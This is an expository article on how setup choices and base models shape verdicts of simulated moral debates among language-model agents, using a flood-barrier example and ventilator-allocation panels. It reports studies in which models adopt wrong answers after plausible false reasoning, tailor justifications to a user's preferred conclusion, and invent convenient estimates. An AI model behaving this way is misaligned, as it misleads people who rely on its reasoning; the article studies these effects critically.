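# How the setup and the underlying model shape the verdicts of simulated moral debates

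## What a simulated moral debate consists of

In a simulated moral debate, language-model agents discuss a moral question, and the discussion ends in a verdict. A designer writes the question, gives each agent a moral theory, a culture or an affected group to speak for, has the agents respond to one another for a few rounds, and then counts their votes or asks another model to decide. The format comes from computer science, where researchers had models debate problems with known answers to try to raise accuracy. Moral questions have no answer key to check a verdict against, so a reader has to judge the verdict by how the designer arrived at it.

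### Language models, agents and persona prompts

A language model is a program that reads text and scores which token might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes how this produces text. The model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle, producing a whole debate speech one token at a time.

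An agent is one participant in the debate, which the designer creates by giving a language model instructions specific to that participant. The trained model that generates the agent's words is the base model. A panel is same-model if all its agents run on one base model, and mixed if they run on two or more. Someone reading a transcript from a same-model panel can easily forget that the Kantian and the utilitarian are the same model with different instructions.

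The persona prompt tells an agent which view to hold and how to argue, but just naming a view does little. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe a discussion system for ethics classes in *Ethics Training Agents*. In pilot sessions, they found that telling an agent to take a deontological perspective (one that judges acts by duties and rules) often produced vague or complicated language, so they switched to characters with an age, a field of study, a writing style and a set of priorities among values. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used a structured file for each persona that listed its principle, typical questions, decision criteria and "forbidden moves". The deontologist may not justify harm by its overall benefits, and the consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, may not appeal to intrinsic rights unless consequences support them. The person writing these rules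 therefore largely decides in advance which arguments an agent can accept.

### Why people stage such debates

Zohny built ADEPT, a debate system for medical ethics, with hospital ethics committees in mind. A committee normally considers each case with one set of members, so nobody learns what a different set would have concluded. Researchers can rerun a simulated debate with two panel members swapped, as Zohny did with two panels on ventilator allocation. Zohny calls this use an "ethical laboratory", a way to find overlooked arguments and see where a disagreement lies. A health board could also test a draft policy on a simulated panel before adopting it, and an ethics committee could use one to speed up its first review of a case.

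Teaching is the other main use. Seo and colleagues put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three and had each group discuss a memory-enhancing smart lens with four agents. Three of the agents represented care ethics, deontology and pragmatism, and the fourth moderated. They report a positive influence on ethical sensitivity, which they measured by asking students to rate statements about their own awareness of ethical problems.

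The verdict matters much more in some of these uses than in others. A class can learn from a good exchange whatever the outcome, and Seo and colleagues' system ends with several solutions instead of a single winner. But a committee that takes a panel's majority as advice relies on the verdict. Zohny advises against that and treats ADEPT's outputs as material for human reflection, with no authority of their own.

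### One debate from start to finish

In an invented case, a coastal town can pay for only one flood barrier, and a council official sets up a simulated panel to advise on which of two districts to protect. The harbour district has 900 residents, mostly tenants on low incomes. The newer eastern district has 1,400, mostly homeowners.

The official starts with the question and a list of options: (A) protect the larger district, (B) protect the poorer one, (C) draw lots, (D) build nothing and help residents of both districts move. At this step the designer decides which facts the agents receive and which answers can win. In Zohny's debates, the agents proposed detailed amendments to the four policies on offer but could vote only for the original four.

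The official next assigns the seats on the panel, each to one moral view or affected group. The four seats go to a consequentialist, a Kantian deontologist, a care ethicist (who puts relationships and vulnerability first) and a representative of the harbour tenants. The homeowners get no seat. The official then writes the persona prompts and has to decide how strict each one should be, for example whether the Kantian may consider the number of people at risk at all.

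The official also has to choose a base model and sampling settings, and decides to run all four agents on one commercial model at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and 0.7 is the setting Zohny reports for OpenAI's o3.

A debate also needs a speaking order. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the two common formats by having models debate blame in everyday conflicts. In a synchronous debate, all agents answer at once and see the others' answers only in the next round. In a round-robin debate, they answer in turn and see what came earlier in the same round. In that experiment, the round-robin format made some models' verdicts depend strongly on who had spoken before them. The official picks round-robin and lets the consequentialist open.

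In round one, the consequentialist argues for A because 1,400 is more than 900. The Kantian prefers C because a lottery respects every resident's equal claim. The care ethicist and the tenants' representative choose B. In round two, the Kantian mentions the representative's point about people who can afford neither insurance nor a move, and switches to B. No one changes position in round three.

The debate ends there because of its stopping rule, the condition for ending the exchange. The official had set the debate to end at full agreement or after three rounds, whichever came first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used agreement or four rounds. With a limit of one round, B would have had two votes and A and C one each, so no option would have had a majority.

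An aggregation rule turns the agents' separate verdicts into one verdict for the whole debate. Under simple majority, B wins three to one. The official could instead have given the transcript to a judge, a model that decides the outcome or scores the arguments but doesn't take part in the debate. In a final call, the model writes a one-page summary for the council. The official decides whether the summary mentions the dissent, or that the majority formed only when the Kantian changed sides.

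### The verdict as a function of choices and chance

All of this fits in one line:

V = F(Q, S, P, M, O, R, A, T; ε)

V is the verdict of the debate. Q is the question with its options, S the seats, P the persona prompts, M the base model or models, O the speaking order, R the stopping rule, A the aggregation rule or judge, T the sampling settings, and ε chance.

The agents generate their arguments during the debate, from the same inputs that produce their votes. Every argument in the transcript is therefore a product of the setup, though it can still affect the verdict, as an intermediate step affects the result of a calculation. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) raises a related worry about single models, whose answers to open-ended questions rest on choices the user never saw. It compares this to statistics, where defensible decisions about outliers or adjustments can change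 whether a result is statistically significant.

Chance enters at the decoder. If token i has the score zᵢ, a sampling decoder picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is now the temperature alone. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between scores, so the top token nearly always wins. A large T shrinks the gaps and gives the others more of a chance. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose those tokens are the letters A to D on an agent's ballot. The last column adds the probability that two independent runs produce the same letter, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

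| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would contradict its earlier ballot more often than not, even with the same setup. In a debate, this randomness can also spread, because the model reads each token it generates before producing the next, and the other agents read the finished speech. One early word can therefore make two runs of the same debate diverge.

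In most systems, setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, so the model takes the top-scoring token every time. Seo and colleagues did this, partly to make their sessions more alike. Two runs can still differ, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. These small differences can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B, given the same prompt alone and in a batch of eight copies, produced texts that diverged at the 58th token, while three other batches matched the solo run exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such differences across types and numbers of processors, and found that they nearly vanished with higher-precision arithmetic.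 A designer who rents a model over the internet rarely controls the hardware, batching or numerical precision, and some providers do not allow a temperature of 0 in every mode.

This adds a modest amount of noise when a single model gives a single answer to a moral question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) put 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum to four models three times each at a temperature of 0.4, and the models' verdicts changed between runs on 4 to 13% of them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five newer models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios. Across three identical calls, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and some variation remained at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested agents that work through many steps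 on tasks with checkable answers, and found that success rates over ten identical runs spanned 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. None of these studies measured a moral debate. The flood panel makes a dozen calls, each of which reads the ones before it, and that could amplify the noise, but a majority vote could also keep a stray ballot from changing the verdict.

A setup therefore yields a probability for each possible verdict, and each run draws one verdict from that distribution. Running the flood debate fifty times would show whether B wins nearly always or just over half the time. This would not be equivalent to polling fifty people, because people differ in how they see the matter, while repeated runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgment. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words like "only",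 found that the model's answers barely changed at temperatures from 0 to 2.

A model that gives the same verdict on every run may still change it when the question is reworded. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested seven models on moral dilemmas at temperatures of 0.7 and 0, and measured greater sensitivity to the question's framing at 0. One plausible reason is that a model at temperature 0 always gives its most likely answer. If rewording the question moves its probability of answering "yes" from 45% to 55%, its answer changes from "no" to "yes" on every run, whereas at 0.7 it would only say "yes" slightly more often.

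### Arbitrary and substantive choices

Any committee's decision depends on who sits on it and what question it faces, so a simulated debate's verdict is not flawed merely because it depends on the setup. Whether that dependence is a problem depends on which choices affect the verdict.

A substantive choice can rightly change the verdict. If the official adds a seat for the homeowners and the panel moves from B to C, the change is a sensible response to hearing from people the panel had left out. An arbitrary choice gives no moral reason for a different verdict. If B wins when listed first and loses when listed third, something has gone wrong, because an option's position on the list has no bearing on who deserves a flood barrier.

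Psychologists have made a similar distinction for data analysis. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) separate decisions whose alternatives are equivalent in principle from decisions whose alternatives are not, and add a third class for cases where the analyst cannot tell. They warn that there is little guidance or consensus on how to judge whether a choice is arbitrary, and that some choices regarded as arbitrary may not be. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) likewise distinguishes meaningful conditions from implementation choices in simulated societies, and finds that results can depend on details that researchers often treat as interchangeable.

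In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments on single models, deleting a sentence or changing a trivial detail such as the weather flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about what chance alone would produce. Changing the layout of the request had a much larger effect. They moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, and verdicts under these structured layouts matched only 67.6% of the time. The test sample held equal numbers of each type of verdict, including the no-fault cases that flip most easily, so verdicts on everyday dilemmas would probably match more often. Where the instructions go is an almost entirely arbitrary choice, but asking for reasons first may not be, since it might lead to a better-considered answer.

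Retelling the dilemma from another point of view, such as the third person, flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The choice of viewpoint seems arbitrary because the events stay the same, but a careful human reader might well discount a first-person account because it comes from one of the parties.

The base model is even harder to classify as an arbitrary or a substantive choice. The official may have picked it for its price, which has no bearing on a resident's claim to a barrier. In that case the choice is arbitrary, and the verdict should stay the same if another model is used. But one model may follow a long argument better than another, which is a legitimate reason to trust its panel more. Models also have their own leanings. Madur's five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios and split on the other 21, many of which moral philosophers also dispute. Contested cases like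 these are the ones people stage debates about. A designer who calls the base model a substantive choice should explain why its leanings deserve consideration, and having access to the model is not a sufficient reason.

### Two readings of a verdict

The council now has a page that recommends B, which it can interpret in two ways. The arguments may explain the result: given these facts and moral views, the case for the poorer district was stronger, and strong enough to persuade a Kantian who started with a different position. Or the setup may explain it, since two of the four seats favoured the tenants from the start, none favoured the homeowners, and the base model may favour whatever sounds protective of the weak. Zohny concedes that something similar could have happened with ADEPT, whose two panels might have preferred the same policy because the underlying model leaned towards options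 that look fair and uncontroversial.

A single transcript can't show whether the arguments or the setup determined the verdict, because the agents give fluent reasons either way. Changing the debate and running it again can help distinguish the two. If the arguments determined the verdict, it should stay the same when the official shuffles the options, lets the tenants' representative speak first or moves the panel to another equally capable model, and it should change when someone removes the argument that persuaded the Kantian. If the setup determined the verdict, removing that argument should make little difference, and one of the arbitrary changes may be enough to overturn it.

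## Whether arguments change the agents' verdicts

In round two of the flood debate, the Kantian cited the tenants' representative and switched from the lottery (C) to protecting the poorer district (B). The representative's argument may have persuaded it, or it may have changed its answer just because it was asked again, as models sometimes do. It may also have followed the other agents, since it could see that two of the three had chosen B. The transcript would read much the same whichever of these caused the switch.

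To find the cause, an experimenter can rerun the agent's second vote with parts of its input removed.

### A second round with and without the other agents

The experiment starts from an agent's first-round answer and runs the second round in three versions. In the first, the agent sees only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider. In the second, it also sees the other agents' answers, without their reasons. In the third, it sees both the answers and the reasons. If the agent changes its answer only in the third version, the reasons are the most likely cause. The agents give their first-round answers alone, so conformity to earlier speakers can't affect them.

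Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this experiment on factual questions. Five agents, all running GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) at a temperature of 0, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose subjects range from law to physics. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of those lacked second-round data, leaving 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each pair went through all three versions of round two.

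| What the agent saw in round two | Agents changing their answer | Accuracy of single agents | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First round, for comparison) | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Its own earlier answer | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Also the others' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Also the others' reasons | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

The first two columns of figures cover the disputed questions, and the last covers all 4,900. In the full version, agents changed their answer in half of the pairs. They also did so in 36.98% of pairs when no other agent was present, so the full version alone doesn't show how many of the changes were due to the arguments.

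Hao and colleagues therefore attribute a change to the other agents only if the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone, as it did in 3,277 pairs. In 960 of these (29.30%), the agent adopted another agent's answer after seeing only the answers. In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its own answer at that stage and adopted another only after reading the reasons. Those 487 make up 9% of all pairs and less than a fifth of the changes in the full version.

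This way of counting can understate the effect of arguments. If an agent changes its answer when reconsidering alone, the change counts as instability, even where a good argument would also have changed it. On the other hand, each version ran only once per pair, so chance may explain some of the 487. Hao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same first-round prompt three times for each of 198 graduate-level questions from another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, and 22.4% of the paired answers disagreed.

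The wording of the control also affects how many answers change. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 16.7%. A debate prompt that tells agents to reconsider after each round will therefore change some verdicts through that wording alone.

These questions had known answers, so the experiment could also show whether the changes helped. Of the 487 changes that needed reasons, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 175 swapped one wrong answer for another. The changes agents made after seeing only the answers turned out slightly better, with 349 corrections and 295 new errors.

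Reading other agents' reasons raised the accuracy of individual agents overall, but not that of the majority vote. The majority was right on 77.35% of questions both when agents read each other's reasons and when each agent reconsidered alone. The version with reasons corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. This result would be expected if discussion preserves the starting distribution of answers on average, as one theory of debate holds.

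How often agents change their answers when reconsidering alone depends heavily on the base model. Each model reconsidered the MMLU-Pro questions on which its own five agents had disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.83%, when it could see the other agents' answers, which may have made its own more stable. A change of verdict on a Qwen3-Plus panel is therefore very weak evidence of persuasion. To interpret such changes, a designer has to measure how often the panel's own model changes its answers when reconsidering alone.

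### Empty reasons and wrong reasons

Even the 487 changes don't prove that the agents followed the reasoning, because an answer may look better supported just for having a paragraph underneath. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing an agent a wrong answer from a single peer and varying what came with it. One version used generic text that praised the option for fitting the overall direction of the question but didn't discuss the question's content.

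| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. Compared with a bare claim, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt that answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. False reasoning about the actual question had the largest effect on all three models. The models therefore responded to the content of arguments, which left them open to well-made arguments for wrong answers.

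The overall rates are too high to apply to ordinary debates. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o agents had already seemed prone to abandon a correct answer. The prompt also told the agent that it had previously given the correct answer, which was true in only 253 cases. In 193 of the other cases, the wrong answer offered was the one the GPT-4o agent had actually given, so "adopting" it could mean returning to its own view.

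Comparisons between the rows are safer because each row uses the same 500 cases, but the texts differed in length as well as content. In a second version with different materials, GPT-4o's adoption rate was only 2 points higher with generic text than with a bare answer, and another 12 points higher with plausible wrong reasoning.

### What changes without an answer key

There is no answer key to show whether the Kantian's switch from C to B was a correction or an error. Some questions about values do have one. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) scored answers to cultural questions as correct or incorrect, and the share of correct decisions rose from 29.5% to 63.7% over the debate. But such a key can at most record what people in a culture accept, so it can't settle which district deserves the flood barrier.

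Without a key, a high rate of change is neither good nor bad in itself. An agent that never moves may be ignoring good arguments, and an agent that always moves may be agreeing with whoever spoke. What an experimenter can still measure is whether good reasons move agents more than bad ones:

D = p(good) − p(bad)

Here p(good) is the probability that an agent adopts a verdict after reading good reasons for it, and p(bad) is the probability after reading bad reasons for the same verdict. If D is near zero, the quality of the arguments made little difference, even if the agents often changed sides.

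In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a scripted user asks a model for advice on a moral dilemma. Half of the 200 dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were of a kind that an AI agent might face. The user might add a morally relevant premise, an irrelevant one or none, and might state a view at the start. The experiment also varied the order of the reasons for and against acting, and whether they arrived in one message or two.

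The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all at a temperature of 0. A Gemini model scored each recommendation from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample, its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time.

All four models changed their final recommendations in response to relevant premises but not irrelevant ones. On everyday dilemmas, the average shift reached 0.66, roughly the distance from "it depends" to "do most of the action". Claude Opus 4.6 shifted least, by up to 0.4. On the AI-agent dilemmas, it shifted by only 0.15 when the new premise favoured acting, though it did respond to premises against acting. A user's stated opinion had much less effect than a relevant premise. It shifted the GPT and Gemini models by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, or 2 to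 6.5% of the scale, and had no significant effect on Claude.

This is encouraging, but the two kinds of premise differed in more than relevance. The irrelevant ones were small talk, such as a remark about the weather, and didn't resemble arguments. The relevant ones came from a model told to change the adviser's mind, and they mostly added facts. In one conversation, a guest asks whether to expose a resort's unethical practices, then reveals that guards search every departing guest's devices and that the ferry leaves in two hours, and asks whether keeping quiet is the only rational choice. New facts like these change what the guest can do, so even a model that can't weigh arguments might give different advice.

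The study therefore shows that these models can tell new information about a case from irrelevant conversation. Agents on a panel usually have a harder task, because the facts stay fixed and even the bad arguments are on topic.

The same conversations also give reason to be cautious about interpreting a changed verdict as a response to an argument. Reversing the order of the two original reasons flipped the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting them in two messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24%. Tennant and colleagues also found that models used more language justifying the user's preferred course after the user had stated one. If models fit their reasons to a preferred conclusion in this way, the reason an agent gives for changing its verdict is poor evidence of what caused the change.

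Irrelevant text also affects some models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In scenarios with a clearly better choice, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, would follow the moral rule fell by over 30% on average after unpleasant stories. Neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too, so much of the drop came from adding any story at all.

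The effects on GPT-4.1, the one large model in the main experiments, were often not significant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, but letting them reason first reduced the effect. Shaw and colleagues used single prompts and mostly small models, whereas Tennant and colleagues added mild small talk to conversations with much stronger models. Either difference could explain their different results. A designer who runs a panel on a small, cheap model has more reason to worry about the mood of the speeches than one who uses a stronger model.

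### How far moral arguments move models

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, come closer to a controlled test of moral arguments. They put 78 dilemmas to eight models, which answered on a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. They then presented each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's earlier answer and an argument for another position. Some trials included the reminder but no argument, so the model reconsidered its moral judgment alone.

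Arguments moved the models a much larger share of the way to nearby positions than to distant ones. When an argument supported a position one or two points away, the models covered 30 to 50% of the gap. At four points or more, they covered 7 to 24%. To check whether the arguments for distant positions were weaker, Wang and Koch had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, among other qualities. Adjusting for those ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%.

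The models discounted conclusions far from their own views even when the arguments for them were rated as highly as the others. Some discounting is reasonable, since a claim far from one's considered view needs more support. The ratings don't rule out an effect of argument quality, because every argument was written to persuade and none was deliberately bad.

The effect of distance largely disappeared when Wang and Koch repeated the test on 17 factual questions with four of the models. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to apply Hao and colleagues' percentages to moral debates. GPT-4o may adopt a peer's answer to a physics question far more or far less readily than a peer's view on flood barriers.

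Another experiment tested seven of the eight models in panels of four agents, with every agent in a panel running the same model. One agent gave its view, read arguments from the other three, whose positions were assigned, and answered again. The five more capable models mostly held their position against two opponents and one ally, but some gave way when all three opposed them. Because every opponent also gave an argument, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments.

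### A control design for moral debates

A full test would combine the controls from the factual experiments with deliberate changes to the arguments. For the flood panel, the official could save the state of the debate after round one and rerun the Kantian agent's second vote many times, changing only what the agent reads.

| What the Kantian reads before voting again | What frequent switches to B would suggest |
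|---|---|
| Its own first vote | Its first vote was unstable |
| The other agents' votes | It follows the others' votes |
| Votes and the real arguments | The arguments matter, if switches are more frequent than in the other rows |
| Votes and irrelevant text of the same length | Any text under a vote adds weight |
| Votes and shuffled arguments, taken from other dilemmas | Moral-sounding language is enough |
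| Votes and swapped arguments, with the case for A under the votes for B | The vote counts for more than the argument under it |

The first three rows repeat Hao and colleagues' design. The other three test whether an argument's content matters. To measure D, the official would add a version in which the argument for B contains a serious flaw. The prompt should always show the Kantian its real first vote. When Wang and Koch falsely told GPT-4o that a position was its own previous answer, it came to favour that position over its original one in 91% of trials, compared with 17% when they attributed it to another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models.

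Each row also needs plenty of runs. With n runs per row, the standard error of the difference between two rows is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of switching. If both are near one half, fifty runs per row give a standard error of 10 percentage points, too large to detect anything but a big difference. Four hundred runs bring it down to 3.5.

None of these studies ran the full set on moral questions, though another study may have. Hao and colleagues compared empty and wrong reasons only on factual questions. Wang and Koch tested bare positions and full arguments in separate experiments, and did not swap arguments between positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one agent tried to change another's view of a moral problem. One prompt limited the persuader to facts, and another limited it to appeals to values. This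 varied the kind of argument but did not control its quality, since either kind can be good or bad.

The experiment also needs a way to judge which reasons are good. A model could rate them, but the experiment would then measure agreement with that model's judgments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) suggests caution about relying on such ratings. It describes training a model to argue dilemmas from assigned ethical theories, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged best. The model became more decisive and dropped many of its caveats, but it also became easy to sway. The paper concludes that training can improve consistency without improving moral judgment.

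Planted flaws are safer because people can recognise them whatever their moral views. The official could say the harbour district has 1,900 residents instead of 900, or make an argument that contradicts its own premises. If the Kantian finds the flawed version as convincing as the original, D is near zero, which is a problem whichever district deserves the barrier.

An agent's response to arguments can also be judged against its persona prompt. A Kantian agent instructed not to add up benefits should resist the argument that 1,400 is more than 900 and take seriously an argument about equal claims. Doing so shows that the agent follows its assigned theory, though that theory may still be wrong for the case.

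No version of the test can show how an agent would respond to an argument that nobody on the panel makes. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, some agents started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 49.2% had no peer with the correct answer. On the flood panel, nobody argued for option D, which was to help residents of both districts move, and nobody spoke for the homeowners.

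## Which moral views get a seat

Whoever picks the seats decides who votes and limits what the panel can consider, because an argument can affect the verdict only if some agent makes it. Zohny tested the effect of this choice by running a moral debate about ventilators twice, with two of the six seats changed.

### Two panels on ventilator allocation

In Zohny's scenario, an English health system has 32 ventilators for 58 adults who will need one within 72 hours. The panel has to recommend one of four rules, all of which use a score for each patient's chance of short-term survival.

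1. **Dynamic prognosis.** The patients with the best scores get ventilators. A committee reassesses them every 48 hours and can move a ventilator from a patient who has worsened to someone else.
2. **Weighted lottery.** The ranking is the same, and a lottery settles ties for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
3. **One-shot allocation.** The first score decides, and nobody loses a ventilator so that another patient can have it.
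4. **Essential workers.** This works like option 1, with an extra point for health and infrastructure workers.

In each debate, six agents, all running OpenAI's o3, gave opening statements and rebuttals, then voted by secret ballot. Four personas sat on both panels: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a consequentialist, and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. In debate 1, the other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. In debate 2, they were a Kantian deontologist and a "legal arbiter", who goes by statute and precedent.

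| Option | Votes in debate 1 | Votes in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | 2 (nurse, consequentialist) | 0 |
| 2. Weighted lottery | 4 (disability-rights advocate, Catholic bioethicist, virtue ethicist, care ethicist) | 4 (disability-rights advocate, legal arbiter, consequentialist, nurse) |
| 3. One-shot allocation | 0 | 2 (deontologist, virtue ethicist) |
| 4. Essential workers | 0 | 0 |

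Both panels chose option 2 by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it both times. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from option 1 to option 2, and the virtue ethicist moved from option 2 to option 3. Zohny writes in the abstract that four continuing personas changed their final positions, but the vote tables show only three.

The reasons changed along with the votes. In debate 1, the nurse wanted to be able to take ventilators from patients who could no longer benefit. In debate 2, the nurse praised option 2 because it never forced staff to remove a ventilator from an improving patient for someone else's sake. The virtue ethicist first liked that the lottery shared out luck openly, and later described ventilation as a covenant with the patient that only option 3 would guarantee. The deontologist also rejected option 2, because the extra lottery tickets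 treated people unequally.

The two debates differed more in their support for withdrawing ventilators than in which option won. Options 1 and 4 allow the committee to take a ventilator from one patient for another, and option 3 forbids it. Option 2 doesn't mention the issue, but the agents assumed that it ruled out such withdrawals. On that reading, debate 1 split four to two against withdrawal, and debate 2 was unanimously against it. Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome. The coalitions and the support for withdrawal did change, but the recommended policy stayed the same, possibly because the base model favoured it.

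### A seat's vote and its influence

A new persona can change the result directly, through its own vote, and indirectly, by changing how other personas vote. We can use the vote tables to separate these effects by calculating what the result would have been if the four continuing personas had kept their votes from debate 1 and the deontologist and the legal arbiter had voted as they did in debate 2.

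| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Newcomers' votes added, others unchanged | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Debate 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Replacing the two agents directly reduced option 2's total by one vote, because both departing agents had supported it and only one of the newcomers did. That change alone would have left it ahead by three votes to two and one, but without a majority. Among the continuing personas, option 2 gained the nurse and the consequentialist and lost the virtue ethicist, which offset the direct effect and returned its total to four.

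This calculation doesn't show which newcomer influenced whom. Zohny suggests that the legal arbiter swayed the nurse and the consequentialist by claiming that no English legal authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to reallocate it. That is plausible, because the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist had already opposed withdrawal on moral grounds in debate 1 without persuading the nurse or the consequentialist. But the deontologist arrived at the same time and also opposed withdrawal, and the departure of the other two agents may have mattered too.

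Changing one seat at a time would help separate the seats' effects. A designer could fill one seat with either the Catholic bioethicist or the deontologist and the other with either the care ethicist or the legal arbiter, making four panels. The designer could also let a newcomer speak but not vote, so that any change in the other agents' votes must come from its influence or from chance. To measure only the direct effect of the newcomer's vote, the designer could have it vote without speaking.

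The consequentialist's change of mind is especially suspect. In debate 1, it estimated that option 1 would save six to nine more people than rules without reallocation. In debate 2, it put the loss from choosing option 2 at under 2% of survivors, which is at most about one person even if all 58 patients lived. The patients, ventilators and rules had not changed. It also claimed that better public trust, fewer lawsuits and lower staff turnover would be worth about 75 quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length and quality of life), but gave no data. Zohny criticises this reasoning as "adaptively convenient". The new mix of moral views in the debate may have led the agent to invent a different estimate.

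Chance could also explain some of the changes, because Zohny ran each panel only once, at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose a persona's vote differs between two runs of the same panel with probability p, and that the four personas vary independently. The probability that at least three of them change by chance is then

P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

If p is 0.1, this comes to 0.4%, and the new seats look like the better explanation. It rises to 8% if p is 0.3, and to 31% if p is 0.5. Nobody has published p for these panels. In tests by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, single models changed their verdicts between runs on 4 to 13% of everyday dilemmas, but a debate could be less stable. The agents also read one another's speeches, so one unusual speech might change several votes at once, which would make three changes more likely than the formula predicts. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to show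 how consistent the outcomes are. Several dozen runs of each panel would show whether the nurse stops voting for option 1 when the seats change or just votes for it some of the time.

### When one view takes several seats

A moral view's influence also depends on how finely the designer divides it. In the first round of the flood debate, two votes went to protecting the poorer district (B), one to protecting the larger district (A), and one to drawing lots (C).

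Suppose the official finds "consequentialist" too broad and splits that seat into three. An act utilitarian judges each act by its effect on total wellbeing, a rule utilitarian judges the rules that people follow, and a preference utilitarian counts satisfied preferences. All three vote for A, which now leads with three votes against two and one, although the debate includes no new facts or interests. In general, splitting one of n seats into k variants raises that view's share of the votes from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), which in this case is from a quarter to a half.

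The original panel may have had the same problem. Its care ethicist and tenants' representative both gave special weight to vulnerable people, so a critic could say that one view had two votes. A critic might also object that ADEPT's debate 1 gave two seats to agents who opposed withdrawal for overlapping reasons.

Voting theorists have studied a related problem with similar candidates. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running against Michelle for class treasurer at age 12. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, when the winner is an outsider, which outsider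 wins. The usual rule, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes.

Independence of clones applies directly to a panel's list of options. If the official divided B into two nearly identical building plans, B's two supporters might split between them and lose the lead. Duplicating a seat has the opposite effect, because it gives the same moral view more votes. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, since a rule that satisfies it still counts three utilitarians as three voters.

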